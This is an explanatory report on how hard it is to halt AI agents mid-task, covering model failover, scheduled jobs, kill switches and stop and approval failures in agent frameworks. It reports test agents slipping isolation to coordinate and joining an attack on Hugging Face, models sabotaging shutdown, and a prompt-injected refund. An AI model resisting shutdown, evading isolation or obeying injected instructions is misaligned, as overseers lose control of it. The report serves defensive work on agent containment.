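# How to stop an AI agent that is already in the middle of a task

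## What an AI agent consists of and what stopping one means

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that carries out its decisions by using tools, accounts and other services. A chatbot answers questions with text, while an agent can also send an email, change a database record or pay a bill, often over many steps and with little supervision. This makes an agent harder to stop partway through a task, because several organizations are involved in the work. The model usually runs on one company's servers, the software that acts for it runs on another's, and a third party runs the bank or mail service that completes the action.

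The difficulty bears on a common reply to worries about dangerous AI, that people could simply switch it off. President Trump gave a version of that reply in September 2026, saying that we "always have something to stop them". The news outlet Axios countered in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) that strong AI systems run across many computers, with "no single plug to pull". The essay *Can't we just unplug it?* adds that a system might become powerful too fast for anyone to react, and that it is unclear who "we" are and how we would agree to act. Those doubts mostly concern very capable systems, but stopping an agent is already difficult with much less capable office software that has no tendency to resist.

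Halting a group of agents may not end what they were doing, because newly started agents can resume it even if none of the halted ones survive. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case at OpenAI. During internal tests of hacking ability, agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another used the shared credentials of a software repository to create a message board. After the experiments were halted and the repository was wiped, newly started agents built another board within two days, and roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it. About 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

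*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study, used two language models to classify some 1,400 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI. In roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 incidents that Perez retained, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but absent, incidents involving agentic systems mostly lacked the technical means to stop them, while those involving fraud or biased scoring mostly lacked anyone with the legal authority to do so. Because the catalogue records harms, it probably misses many systems that somebody stopped in time, so the 80 percent figure does not estimate how often stopping fails in general.

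### How a request becomes an action

The model takes in text and produces text. It normally runs on the servers of a company called the model provider, which answers requests sent to a network address called the model endpoint. The deployer is the person or organisation that sets the agent to work and gives it access. The agent program, which engineers often call a harness, is ordinary software that sits between the deployer and the model. It sends prompts to the model, reads the replies and executes the tool calls they contain.

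Anthropic, in *How tool use works*, its documentation for developers who build on the Claude models, gives the basic rule: "The model never runs anything on its own." The work goes round in a loop:

1. The agent program sends the model the task, the conversation so far and a description of each available tool.
2. The model replies. If it needs something done, the reply contains a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments, such as a payee and an amount.
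3. The agent program reads the tool call and runs the operation.
4. The program sends a new request containing the earlier messages, the model's reply and the result, and the loop begins again.

The loop ends when the model replies without a tool call, or when the program reaches a limit of its own. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), a catalogue of design decisions for such programs, gives that limit as about 100 rounds in Joshi's own software. It also treats each reply as a request that the program may decline, since a separate layer of rules decides whether a tool call may run.

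Perez uses email to illustrate the division of labour. When a model is told to send an email, it only outputs a request, and the program with access to the mail account sends the message. Similarly, text in which a model resists its own shutdown has no effect until a program executes something in it. This is only partly reassuring, because the program is built to execute the model's requests.

Most tool traffic goes through the deployer's own code, but Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers. The model may go through several rounds of tool use there before a reply reaches the deployer.

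Because the program sends the history again with every request (step 4), the state of the task is in that history, not in the model. A different model can therefore take over from the same history. Joshi describes programs that switch models automatically when the first is overloaded or has used up its quota, in some designs to another vendor's model.

### Memory, credentials and other agents

An agent's short-term memory is the text that goes into the current request, and it often also has long-term memory in files or a database. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six agents with email accounts and command-line access for two weeks in a live laboratory setting, while twenty researchers tried to make them misbehave. When one researcher pressed an agent to delete people's names, it removed them from its memory files, but they remained in its current conversation.

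Memory can also outlive the agent program. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service that keeps each session's log outside the program. If the program crashes, a new copy reads the log and resumes from the last recorded event, so the agent is not the same thing as any one running process.

Most useful tools need a credential, which is a key, password or token that lets the agent use an account or service. By supplying one, the deployer gives the agent delegated access, meaning permission to act on the deployer's behalf. This access can be narrow, such as permission to read a calendar but not change it. The credential may be stored separately from the model and the agent program. In Anthropic's hosted service, it stays in a vault and an intermediary attaches it to outgoing requests, so neither the model nor the program ever receives it.

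An agent can also start sub-agents, which receive part of its task and part of its authority. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) reproduces the description that one coding agent's model receives of its tool for starting sub-agents. The tool returns an identifier for the new agent, which uses its parent's model unless the parent chooses another. Agents also depend on agents they did not start. Zhan and colleagues distinguish authority, which passes down a tree from parent to child, from information, which passes between branches whenever one agent reads what another has written. A list of an agent's descendants does not show these links between branches.

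"Stopping the agent" is therefore ambiguous. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) use the term *agent instance* for one running copy that works for a particular user, with its own history, tools and memory. They compare it to a process in an operating system, where the same program can run many times. They note that the comparison is imperfect because a provider may handle requests from several instances together on the same hardware. There may therefore be no machine that could be unplugged to stop one instance without affecting other instances.

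### Work that continues without a conversation

Some of an agent's work is done by scheduled jobs, which are programs set to run later or repeatedly, with or without the model. OpenClaw, the open-source agent program that Shapira and colleagues used, started the model on a schedule in two ways. A regular check-in prompted it, every 30 minutes by default, to go through a checklist, and other jobs started it at particular times, such as seven in the morning for a briefing.

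Others never call it. In the same study, a researcher asked an agent to write the time of its last check into a file and then watch whether the file went stale. The agent started two background scripts, both endless loops, and announced "Setup Complete!" When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, the agent correctly listed the problems, including that the scripts would be hard to kill, but left the existing ones running. A later request to relay messages between two agents produced a recurring job with no end date. These were exploratory trials on agents with unrestricted command-line access, and they don't measure how often this happens, but they show that a routine request can leave behind processes that run indefinitely.

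An action in flight is one that the agent has requested but that has not fully taken effect, such as a bank transfer that has not settled. The agent program has handed it to another system and may have no further part in it.

### An invented example

The following company and its invoice agent are invented. The agent reads suppliers' bills, checks them and arranges payment. At 10:05 one morning, while it is at work, somebody shuts off its model endpoint. At that moment:

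- The agent holds an access token, a temporary credential, issued at 09:50 and valid for 60 minutes. It also holds a longer-lived refresh token, which can obtain new access tokens.
- Its program switches to a second model provider if the first one fails.
- It has started one sub-agent, and it shares a supplier-checking agent with the purchasing department.
- A payment that it requested at 10:04:58 has not settled.
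- Forty emails are waiting in a queue.
- A script that it wrote pays approved invoices at 02:00 each night without calling any model.

### Five things that "stopping" can mean

Someone who says that the invoice agent has stopped could mean any of the following.

1. **No new decisions.** No model produces further output for the agent. Here that has to be true at both model providers, and for the sub-agent too.
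2. **No new tool calls.** The agent program starts no further action. One reply can contain several tool calls, so a program may still have some to execute after the model's last decision.
3. **No usable authority.** No service still accepts a credential or permission that derives from the agent's delegated access. This covers both tokens, whatever the sub-agent received and whatever the nightly script uses to make payments.
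4. **No pending effects.** Nothing that the agent has already requested, queued or scheduled can still take effect. The payment, the emails and the script all fall under this.
5. **Past effects repaired.** Somebody has reversed what the agent did wrongly or, where the original cannot be erased, has offset it with a compensating action such as a refund.

Any of these conditions can hold while others fail. A model can keep producing text while its program executes none of it. A bank can refuse every new request from the agent and still complete a transfer that it accepted a minute earlier. If the first four conditions all hold, the agent has reached quiescence, which means that nothing started under its authority can still cause a new effect. An agent whose program is idle but still has a valid token is not quiescent.

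Published definitions of a stop differ in how much they cover. Joshi requires that no tool starts and no request goes to a model once the program has accepted a stop, which covers the first two meanings. *Stop Means Stop* (2026), a study of the control functions in agent software, sets a stricter condition for cancelling a run, which is that the run has no further effect once the caller has observed the stop. This partly covers the fourth meaning, though a script scheduled for 02:00 may no longer count as part of the run. No halt achieves the fifth. Perez distinguishes at least six places where someone could halt an agent, from the model down to the power supply, and finds that a halt at any of them leaves sent messages, placed orders and altered records as they are.

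How much each meaning of stopping matters depends on the work. When Zhan and colleagues let faulty data spread among cooperating agents and then raised an alarm, 76 of the actions they wanted to prevent were still preventable. The agents had already issued one of these, and the other 75 would have come from work that had not yet run. In a system like that, stopping new decisions and tool calls prevents nearly all of those actions. It would do little for the invoice company, whose payment, forty emails and nightly script need no further decision from anyone.

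The supplier-checking agent has to stop working for the invoice agent, but the purchasing department still needs it, so stopping it entirely would also do damage. Zhan and colleagues found the same problem in a smart home where a household assistant had received a bad schedule. Stopping the whole team of agents around the fault prevented every wrong command to a lamp, but it also left the residents without an assistant.

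## What keeps running when the model endpoint is shut off

Shutting off a model endpoint prevents an agent from making new decisions with that model, but it usually does not end the agent's work. The agent program may switch to another model, and much of what the first model started can finish without any model. This matters for the "kill switch" under discussion in American politics, which is largely a switch at the model's developer. In *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, McEachran (2026) describes it as a requirement that companies cut off access to their frontier models. One such bill, the AI Kill Switch Act of July 2026, would require large developers to be able to stop a model's output, end access to the model, suspend a particular pattern of use and shut a system down. Perez points out that none of these measures covers the servers that run a customer's agent program.

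### The case for shutting off the endpoint

An agent's loop needs a reply from the model in every round, so it cannot continue without them. The agent program is ordinary software and cannot read an error message and work out a way around it. After the shut-off, it can do only what the model has already requested. An agent that needs eighty replies to break into a computer network and loses its model after thirty will probably not get in. The experiment by Zhan and colleagues with faulty data is consistent with this, since nearly all the harm they could still prevent would have come from work that had not yet run.

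The model provider also does not need to find the agent program. The program may be running on a server unknown to the provider, in more copies than the deployer has tracked. When the provider shuts off the model, every copy that relies on it loses access at once. Anthropic, for example, withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 from all users in June 2026.

Unlike an instruction to stop, shutting off the endpoint does not require the model's cooperation, because a model that receives no requests cannot resist. Perez cites more than 100,000 trials in which Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a task and then tried to shut them down partway through. Some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in up to 97 percent of runs, even when explicitly told to allow shutdown. Putting that instruction in the system prompt, the standing instructions that rank above a user's messages, made most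 models more likely to resist. These situations were artificial, and Perez notes that resistance was much rarer, at about 16 percent, in a test built from realistic and harmless scenarios.

This argument is strong if the agent has no other model to call and little is left to happen once the decisions stop. The invented invoice agent meets neither condition.

### The invoice agent after 10:05

Suppose the last reply the program receives before the shut-off contains three tool calls. One requests a payment, one marks two more invoices as approved, and one changes a supplier's bank details. The program requests the payment at 10:04:58, and somebody shuts off the endpoint at 10:05. The program then executes the other two calls anyway, because it already has them and needs nothing more from the model.

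The program then sends the results to the model and gets an error. It switches to the second model provider, whose model receives the task history and continues with the next invoice. Both of the agent's tokens still work, so the agent has everything it had before the shut-off except its original model.

If somebody also shuts off the second endpoint, the invoice agent makes no more decisions. If its sub-agent depends on the same two providers, it halts too, after the program executes any tool calls left from the sub-agent's last reply. The supplier-checking agent also serves the purchasing department, so it may use a different model. In that case, it finishes any check the invoice agent has already requested, but the invoice agent no longer has a model to process the result.

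The mail server sends the forty emails because they are finished messages. Forty requests for the model to write an email would instead stay in the queue, and the program might start on them as soon as somebody restored the endpoint. The bank also settles the payment it received at 10:04:58.

At 02:00, nearly sixteen hours after the shut-off, the nightly script runs and pays the two invoices that the program marked as approved just after 10:05. If one of them comes from the supplier whose bank details the program changed, that payment goes to the new account.

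No model has made a decision for the agent since both endpoints were shut off, but the company has still paid at least three bills and sent forty emails. The shut-off did stop the agent from processing bills it had not yet read. How much that helped depends on whether the dangerous bills were unread or already approved.

### Switching to a backup model

The switch to a second provider is an ordinary reliability feature. OpenClaw's *Model failover*, a page in the official documentation of the open-source agent program that Shapira and colleagues used, sets out what happens when a model stops answering:

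1. For temporary rate limits and provider failures, the program first tries the same model again, up to a limit. It continues the existing transcript and keeps completed work, and it instructs the agent to inspect any interrupted action before deciding whether to repeat it. The deployer does not have to configure anything for this.
2. The program then tries other credentials that it holds for the same provider.
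3. If those fail too, it moves to the next model on a list of backups that the deployer has configured.

A provider who blocks one key may not have blocked the agent, which can continue with another key from the same provider. An effective block has to cover every account the agent can use, or the model itself.

OpenClaw also lets scheduled jobs use the configured backup models. A job set to start the agent at 7 a.m. can therefore use a backup, even if nothing was running when someone shut off the usual model.

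An unofficial guide from Molt Founders, a community site for OpenClaw users, lists the errors that make the program switch to a backup: rate limits, timeouts, refused credentials and server failures at the provider. A deliberate shut-off is likely to produce one of these errors. A provider that refuses a customer's key on purpose returns much the same response as it would if the key had expired, and the program switches either way. A shut-off at one provider therefore achieves less when the deployer has prepared well for outages.

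The guide's sample configuration lists two Anthropic models, then one from OpenAI, and finally one from the Chinese company Z.ai. If both American companies shut off access, the agent would still have a working model.

If the first model was faulty, its replacement may behave better. But if the trouble began with a malicious instruction hidden in a supplier's bill, the danger remains, because the program passes the full history, including that instruction, to the new model.

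OpenClaw switches to a backup model only if the deployer has listed one and given the program a credential for it, and the documentation does not indicate how many deployers do so. Shutting off endpoints ends the agent's ability to decide only once every model on the list has failed, and OpenClaw then reports an error to the user.

### Six sites where somebody could halt an agent

The endpoint is only one of the six sites that Perez distinguishes, and a halt at any of them is partial.

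| Site | What a halt there achieves | What can survive it |
|---|---|---|
| Model output | The model issues no further instructions | Instructions that it has already issued |
| Interfaces to tools and services | The program loses a way of acting on other systems | Another attempt, another tool or another route |
| The program's server | That copy of the program stops | A new copy elsewhere, and the model |
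| The model's servers | The model stops answering requests | The program and the tool calls that it holds |
| Compute hardware | The model loses the processors that it runs on | The program, and models on other processors |
| Power supply | Equipment on that supply stops | Equipment elsewhere and all outside effects |

A provider can shut off an endpoint by halting the model's servers, which cuts off every customer, or by halting model output for one customer, which leaves the others with access. The agent program receives no reply in either case.

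An operator can instead halt the agent at its tool interfaces. If the invoice company cuts off the agent's access to the bank, the agent can't make new payment requests through that connection, even if it switches to a backup model. However, because the model is still running, the agent can read the refusal and look for an alternative, such as emailing a colleague in accounts to ask for a manual payment. The nightly script may also have its own connection to the bank.

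Stopping the program's server would probably have helped the invoice company most. It would have ended the loop, prevented the program from executing the two waiting tool calls, and stopped the nightly script if that ran on the same server. It would not have affected the emails, which were on the mail server, or the payment, which was at the bank. Perez's main objection to relying on stopping the server is that the program can start again elsewhere. Some services, including Anthropic's hosted one, are built to restart programs this way.

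Perez uses "compute hardware" to mean the specialized processors in the model's servers. Export controls, the main legal instrument aimed at these chips, govern who may acquire them but do not switch off chips already in use. Perez discusses proposals for processors that would work only while a manufacturer or regulator kept renewing their authorization, so they would stop by default, without a command. For the invoice company, though, this would have the same effect as shutting off the endpoint. The program would switch to its second provider, and the script would run at 02:00.

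Cutting the power stops only the equipment on that supply. Cutting power to the program's server usually leaves the model running, and vice versa. Perez adds that a power cut may destroy or corrupt the logs needed to reconstruct what the agent did. At the invoice company, those logs might be the quickest way to discover that the nightly script exists.

Perez does not present the six sites as a complete list, or as the order in which to shut a system down. The attack on Hugging Face revealed another site, the shared software repository through which OpenAI's agents communicated. Closing that channel would have removed one way for the agents to coordinate, but it would not have stopped any of them from working.

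Stopping an agent at all six sites does not undo the effects it has already produced outside its own execution environment, including in systems that the deployer owns. Perez calls these effects the "blind spot of stop". A halt removes a cause of future actions, but the payment order is already in the bank's system and the changed bank details are in the company's database. Both records no longer depend on the model, the program or the electricity that powered them.

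Some of these effects are still pending, like the unsettled payment, and the service that holds them may be able to cancel them. Others are complete, like an email that has reached its recipient. A completed change can also keep causing harm. Every later payment to that supplier will use the new bank details until somebody corrects the record, including payments by employees who have never dealt with the agent.

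### CrowdStrike's AI Kill Switch

On 3 November 2026, the computer-security company CrowdStrike released a commercial tool for this kind of halt, the AI Kill Switch, as part of Falcon Guardian, its product for monitoring and controlling AI agents. Two months earlier, the technology news site SiliconANGLE had reported a CrowdStrike executive as saying that the company had no kill switch for a rogue agent, at least not in the form customers might expect.

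The switch acts at a gateway, a server that routes requests from a company's software to AI models. According to EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026), the switch can use CrowdStrike's own gateway or another company's gateway connected to the agent. When an administrator uses the switch, the gateway blocks the agent's access to its models. The model provider keeps serving everyone else.

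Blocking requests at the gateway has an advantage over a shut-off at one provider. If the invoice agent's requests to both of its providers pass through the gateway, the company can block both at once, so the agent can't switch to its backup model. The company can also do this without asking either provider to act.

The advantage disappears if the agent can reach a model without going through the gateway. CrowdStrike's chief business officer, Daniel Bernard, has said that every enterprise already has AI running "across multiple gateways, models, and APIs" (an API is an interface through which one program calls another). Bernard was arguing for connecting CrowdStrike's products to many other companies' gateways. When a company's AI traffic is spread out in this way, a block at a single gateway may miss part of it.

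CrowdStrike's publicity describes a broader capability than CrowdStrike has released. The press release, as quoted in Slashdot's *Can CrowdStrike's New 'AI Kill Switch' Shut Down Rogue AI Agents?* (2026), describes terminating an agent where it runs, preventing it from relaunching and cutting off its access to the corporate network. Those measures would act on the agent program, so they would address much of what keeps running when model access is blocked. But EconoTimes reported at the launch that only the control over model access was live. CrowdStrike was still developing controls over cloud environments, identities, online applications, browsers and the computers that agents run on. It planned to add termination on those computers soon but had given no date. CrowdStrike (2026) introduced the switch as quick control over model access and a foundation for coordinated containment.

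In late November, CrowdStrike's product page, *Secure AI agents everywhere they operate*, still described the switch as a way to cut off access to "designated AI models and providers" through the gateway. It listed blocking by type of agent as "coming soon", along with discovery of agents on cloud systems. Until blocking by type is available, a company that blocks a provider to stop one agent may also cut off other software that reaches the same provider through the gateway.

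At the invoice company, the current switch could stop the agent from making further decisions, as long as no request bypassed the gateway. It would not affect the two waiting tool calls, the emails, the payment or the nightly script. Gartner analyst Apeksha Kaushik, quoted in *CSO Online* (via Slashdot), compares a kill switch to an emergency brake rather than a rewind button. Kaushik warns that it may not reverse messages already sent or transactions already begun, and that its value depends on how quickly somebody notices the problem and which environments it covers.

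### When shutting off the endpoint is enough

Shutting off the endpoint is enough when the harm depends on decisions the model has not yet made. For example, if an agent only drafts replies to customers and a person reads and sends each one, nothing happens after the shut-off unless that person acts. Such an agent may also hold no credential that could do damage, in which case there is little else to stop.

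Shutting off the endpoint can also be enough to stop an agent with wide powers, if the agent acts one step at a time and each step takes effect at once. For example, an agent searching a company's network for confidential files opens a folder, reads the contents and decides where to look next. Once the model stops responding, the agent can make at most the tool calls in the last reply. This holds only if the agent could not start background programs or schedule jobs, so the deployer has to restrict those powers before the agent starts work. The shut-off must also cover every model that the agent's program can reach with any of its keys.

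Even then, the program may keep trying the model and resume once it gets a reply, so the halt lasts only as long as the shut-off. That may be long enough for a deployer to stop the program and withdraw the credential. A deployer can check beforehand whether an agent belongs in this category by blocking a test copy's access to every model and watching it for at least a day, so that any nightly job has time to run. If the invoice company had done this, it would have discovered the script at two o'clock the next morning.

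Shutting off the endpoint is the right response when the danger lies in the model's answers rather than in a particular task. If a model gives users usable instructions for a cyberattack, shutting off the endpoint prevents further answers, as long as only the provider runs the model.

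## Stop, cancel and timeout functions in agent software

A stop button acts on the agent program, not on the model. It can do more than a shut-off at the endpoint because the program holds the tool calls the model has requested and usually started the tools that are running. If somebody had pressed stop at 10:05, the invoice agent's program could have discarded its two waiting tool calls. Whether a program does this depends on how its developers wrote it. In tests of widely used agent software, the stop, cancel and timeout functions often did less than their names suggest.

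### What happens when somebody presses stop

A stop passes through several pieces of software and can fail at each of them.

1. **The signal reaches the agent program.** In a command-line program, the user typically presses Ctrl-C, and the operating system interrupts the program. This is simple, but the signal carries no reason. Other programs use a structured request that goes ahead of any queued messages and records who asked for the stop.
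2. **The program's loop checks for the signal.** Joshi compares two designs. A program that checks once per round does little extra work, but a tool can start between two checks. A program that checks before every tool call and every request to the model closes that gap.
3. **The running tool ends.** The program either asks the tool to end or has the operating system kill it. A command may have started other commands, so the program has to deal with the whole group of processes.
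4. **The remote service finishes or drops the request.** If the tool has already sent a request to a bank or a mail server, that request is an action in flight, and ending the tool does not withdraw it.

*Stop Means Stop*, a paper by independent researcher Sajjad Khan, uses the term *commit point* for the moment after which a tool can no longer take back its action by itself, such as when it hands over an email for delivery. A stop that takes effect before the commit point prevents the action. After that, only the receiving service may still be able to prevent it.

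The program also has to close anything else that is still open, such as a request for the user to approve an action. If the user presses stop instead of answering and the request stays on the screen, a later click on "Allow" can still run the action. Joshi lists this among the cases that break a stop function. Another is a stop that arrives while the program is waiting to retry a request or switching to a backup model. The program can treat that stop as another failure of the model. Joshi also believes, but has not fully tested, that after a restart a program can resume work that somebody deliberately stopped, because it still has a record marking the session as crashed.

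These cases matter because people use the stop function routinely. Logs from one person's use of Joshi's program over about three weeks recorded 320 completed turns and 40 that the person stopped. A turn here is everything the program does between receiving a message and handing back control.

### Asking a task to end and killing it

In cooperative cancellation, the software signals a task to end, and the task's own code has to respond. In forced termination, the operating system kills the process without running any more of its code.

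Cooperative cancellation works only where the task can receive the request. Python's standard system for running tasks side by side can interrupt a task that is waiting for something, such as a network reply. It cannot interrupt ordinary code running in a separate thread, where agent software often puts slow tools so that they don't hold up everything else. Khan tested both arrangements in three Python frameworks. When the run was cancelled, a waiting tool ended cleanly, but the same tool in a separate thread carried on and took effect after the framework had reported the cancellation. In JavaScript, which cannot interrupt a pending operation in this way, even a waiting tool carried on. A user who presses stop normally cannot see which kind of tool is running.

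A tool run as a task in Temporal, a system for running long business processes, receives a cancellation only when it sends a "heartbeat", a regular message that it is still working. In Khan's test, a task that sent heartbeats received the cancellation and did nothing further, while an otherwise identical task without heartbeats completed its action after the cancellation. Temporal documents this behaviour, so developers can avoid the problem, but only by adding heartbeats to every slow task.

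Forced termination does not depend on the tool's code. In three runs, Joshi killed an agent program four seconds into a 30-second command, and the command stopped too each time. When Joshi resumed the session, the program sent the model a message that the command's outcome was unknown and that the model should check before repeating it.

Killing a process can leave a file half written or a database locked. It affects only processes on that computer, and may miss some of those. In 15 of 88 runs of Joshi's program, processes that tools had started were still alive one second after the program exited. Joshi did not measure how long they survived. A careful program can ask processes to stop first and, after a few seconds, kill any that are still running.

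Some tools offer no way to cancel. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes an agent program that separates the actions a model proposes from the actions the surrounding application authorizes, but it lists cancellation as a protection against irreversible actions only "where supported".

### A command that finished after the program reported it aborted

Joshi also tested an ordinary stop on Crewroom, the agent program Joshi had built. A scripted stand-in for the model requested a 30-second command, and the test sent Ctrl-C four seconds later. Crewroom immediately recorded the command as "aborted before completion", but the command ran to the end and took effect. Crewroom waited for it to finish and exited after about 30 seconds. This happened in all three runs.

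No new request went to the model after the stop. In terms of the five meanings of stopping, the agent made no new decisions and started no new tool calls, but an effect was still pending.

The false report may do more harm than the delay. If someone resumes the session, the model reads that the command was aborted and may run it again. If the command was a payment, the company could pay twice. The program also exited with the code that conventionally means success, so other software monitoring it would not have detected that someone had stopped it.

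A timeout failed in a similar way. Joshi gave a command a three-second limit, and the program reported that it had timed out after three seconds. But the command kept running until it finished, which held up the turn for 45 seconds. Joshi's rule is that the program must either kill the command and report that it did, or move it to the background and track it until it ends.

These are small tests of one program in one mode, by the person who built it, and the timeout result comes from a single run. But the stop failed the same way each time, so unlucky timing was not the cause. A deployer can repeat the test on any agent that runs commands, using a command that waits 30 seconds and then writes a file. If the deployer presses stop after a few seconds and the file still appears, the stop function did not end the command.

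### Actions that go ahead during an approval pause

Pausing a task keeps its state so that it can continue later, while ending it is meant to be final. Agent software mostly uses pauses for approval. For example, the program may pause before a payment, ask a person to approve it, and then make or drop the payment depending on the answer. The person will probably assume that nothing important happens until they answer.

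Khan tested that assumption on six open-source agent frameworks (libraries of ready-made code for building agent programs). They were LangGraph in its Python and JavaScript versions, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, the OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. For each function, Khan wrote the smallest workflow that could reveal a failure and decided beforehand what would count as one. The tests used no language model because they examined how the framework carries out a given plan, regardless of who or what proposed it. The "action" in each test was writing an entry to a log, which showed when the action happened and how many times. Khan obtained the same results in at least three separate environments.

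Five of the frameworks can ask for approval before an action, and in all five, other actions could go ahead while the request was open. Suppose one reply from the invoice agent's model contains two actions, a payment that needs approval and an email telling the supplier that the money is on its way. The framework handles the two side by side, so the email has already been sent by the time the manager rejects the payment. CrewAI was not comparable because it asks a person for feedback only after a tool has run.

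To find the limits of this failure, Khan generated 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph, each with one approval request. LangGraph works in steps and can run several actions within a step. All 577 actions that shared a step with the approval request ran during the pause. None of the 363 actions that followed the request on its own path did, nor did any of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for a later step. An approval request therefore holds back actions in later steps but not other actions in its own step.

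A faster answer would not help, because LangGraph completes the whole step before it returns control to any software that could deliver the person's decision. In one demonstration, a real web request reached its destination about half a second before the test's scripted rejection.

| Framework | Do other actions run during an approval pause? | Does an action run twice after resuming? | Can an action finish after cancellation? | Can an action finish after a timeout? |
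|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | Yes, in a separate thread | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, in a separate thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes, in a separate thread | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes, in a separate thread | No |
| CrewAI | No approval before actions | No result | Yes | Yes, and the timeout is reported late |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

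The double execution happens because LangGraph resumes by rerunning the paused part of the workflow from its start. If that part charged a customer's card and then asked for approval to send a receipt, approving the receipt would charge the card again. LangGraph's documentation describes this behaviour, so a developer who has read it can put the charge in a different part of the workflow. Three other frameworks save the work completed before the pause and do not repeat it.

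The frameworks differ most in their timeouts. The OpenAI Agents SDK does not let developers set a timeout on a tool that it could not interrupt, so they learn of the problem before the agent runs. CrewAI reports the timeout only after the overdue work has finished and had its effect. LangGraph's Python version and Microsoft's framework had no built-in timeout for a whole run, so Khan tested a common workaround, a time limit set by the surrounding program. The results for these two frameworks therefore partly reflect the workaround.

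Khan objects that the names and documentation of these functions lead people to expect more than the functions do. LangGraph's documentation, for instance, describes pausing the execution of the "graph", its word for the whole workflow. Khan does not call all of this behaviour a bug. Developers normally want parallel work to run independently, and some of the behaviour may be deliberate.

### How often real models trigger the failure

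An action can run during an approval pause only if the model requests it in the same reply as the action that needs approval, or if the developer has built a workflow that runs the two together. Khan measured how often models combine a sensitive action with at least one harmless look-up in the same reply, using ten invented tasks with 100 runs each. GPT-4o did so in 14 percent of the runs in which it called the sensitive tool, Llama 3.3 70B in 8 percent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4 percent and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 2 percent. DeepSeek V4-flash never did so in 975 runs. The rate varied widely by task, and on one clean-up task it was 75 percent for GPT-4o and 90 percent for Llama.

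Khan then connected four models to LangGraph and ran the three tasks most likely to cause trouble. The sensitive action went ahead during the approval pause in 215 of 1,200 runs, which was every run in which the model produced a reply of this kind. The perfect match is not very surprising, because Khan's workflow placed the approval request on one branch and the sensitive action on another, and the earlier tests had already shown how LangGraph handles that arrangement. The experiment was needed to find out how often the models would produce such replies.

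Two models were also tested on tasks that Khan did not write, from a public benchmark of customer-service work for a shop and an airline. They produced 71 batches of tool calls that included a sensitive action, and none of these also included a harmless look-up. GPT-4o put two sensitive actions in the same batch in 9 of its 52 cases. When Khan chose tasks that needed two separate actions, such as releasing software and notifying the team, GPT-4o requested both at once in all 500 runs. More than a third of the benchmark's shop tasks also require at least two changes to the records.

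Public reports give only partial support. Khan found 13 user or maintainer reports of related failures. Six were about repeated work after a pause, five about parallel approval requests and two about cancellation. No user reported that an action had gone ahead while they were still deciding about another. People may not notice when this happens, or may blame the tool, but so far the evidence that it happens comes from experiments.

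An attacker can make an action more likely to go through while an approval request is still open. Khan hid an instruction to issue a refund in a customer's support ticket and gave the ticket to four models 100 times each. GPT-4o requested the refund together with look-ups in 95 runs, Llama in 19, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in none. In all 121 of those runs, the refund went through while the approval request was open.

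### A separate gate for every action

Khan argues that a framework that runs actions in parallel, and pauses only the branch that asked for approval, has three choices. It can make every other action in the step wait, which slows the run. It can let them go ahead, which is the failure described above. Or it can send every action through a checkpoint that tests whether the run is paused. A framework could include such a checkpoint, but Khan built a separate program, SoundGate, so that deployers would not have to wait for each framework to change.

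A tool must ask SoundGate for permission before it acts. The request names the run and carries a key for the action, such as "refund" followed by the order number. SoundGate then applies these checks in order:

1. If somebody has cancelled the run, it refuses.
2. If the same action has already gone ahead in this run, it refuses the duplicate.
3. If a person has already rejected the action, it refuses.
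4. If the action needs approval, it holds the request until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, it lets the action proceed.

A tool can keep running after a cancellation, but the first check blocks its payment request. The second check prevents the double charge after a pause if the repeated action carries the same key. If the framework generates a new key each time, SoundGate can't detect the duplicate.

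In Khan's tests, SoundGate blocked every failure found in the six frameworks. When Khan routed the same 1,200 live runs through it, no action went ahead during an approval pause. Legitimate work was not blocked either. In 20 customer-service episodes where SoundGate approved each change immediately, all 20 changes went through.

The delay was negligible, at about one millisecond per action in episodes that lasted more than 30 seconds. The added code was also short, at 22 lines in Python and 42 in JavaScript. The main drawback is that somebody has to find every tool that can affect the outside world and add a permission check that runs before it acts. If they miss one, that tool acts without a check or a warning. Khan's solution is to have the operating system block the tools from connecting to anything except SoundGate, so that a missed tool fails with an error. Tools that act by writing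 shared files or through other local channels need further restrictions.

SoundGate is also another component that can fail. If it is unreachable, the tools must not act, so an outage halts the agent's work even when nobody wants to stop it. That is probably the right choice for payments, but a company might not accept it for every tool. Khan checked the core logic with randomized tests and formal proof tools and found two defects, one of which could have released the same action twice.

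SoundGate cannot recall an action it has already released. At the invoice company, a cancellation at 10:05 would have stopped the program's two waiting tool calls if they had to pass through SoundGate, but the payment from 10:04:58 would still have settled. The nightly script would have failed only if its payments also had to pass through SoundGate as part of the cancelled run.

### Cancelling one agent or the whole workflow

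When several agents work together, an operator also has to choose how much to stop. Zhan and colleagues compared the built-in controls of LangGraph with those of A2A, a protocol that agents use to pass tasks to one another. A2A could cancel one agent, cancel all of them or block an agent's input. LangGraph could cancel the run, block it and resume it later, or return to a saved checkpoint and rerun the work from there.

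The researchers used workflows like those in their faulty-data experiment and counted a run as contained only if no faulty action reached a protected destination after the alarm. Each built-in control either contained the fault in at most a third of the cases or preserved at most 16 percent of the healthy work without redoing it. Cancelling the agent that caused the fault does not stop the agents that have already read its output, while stopping everything loses healthy work, as it did in the smart home. Zhan and colleagues built a more selective control to avoid this trade-off.

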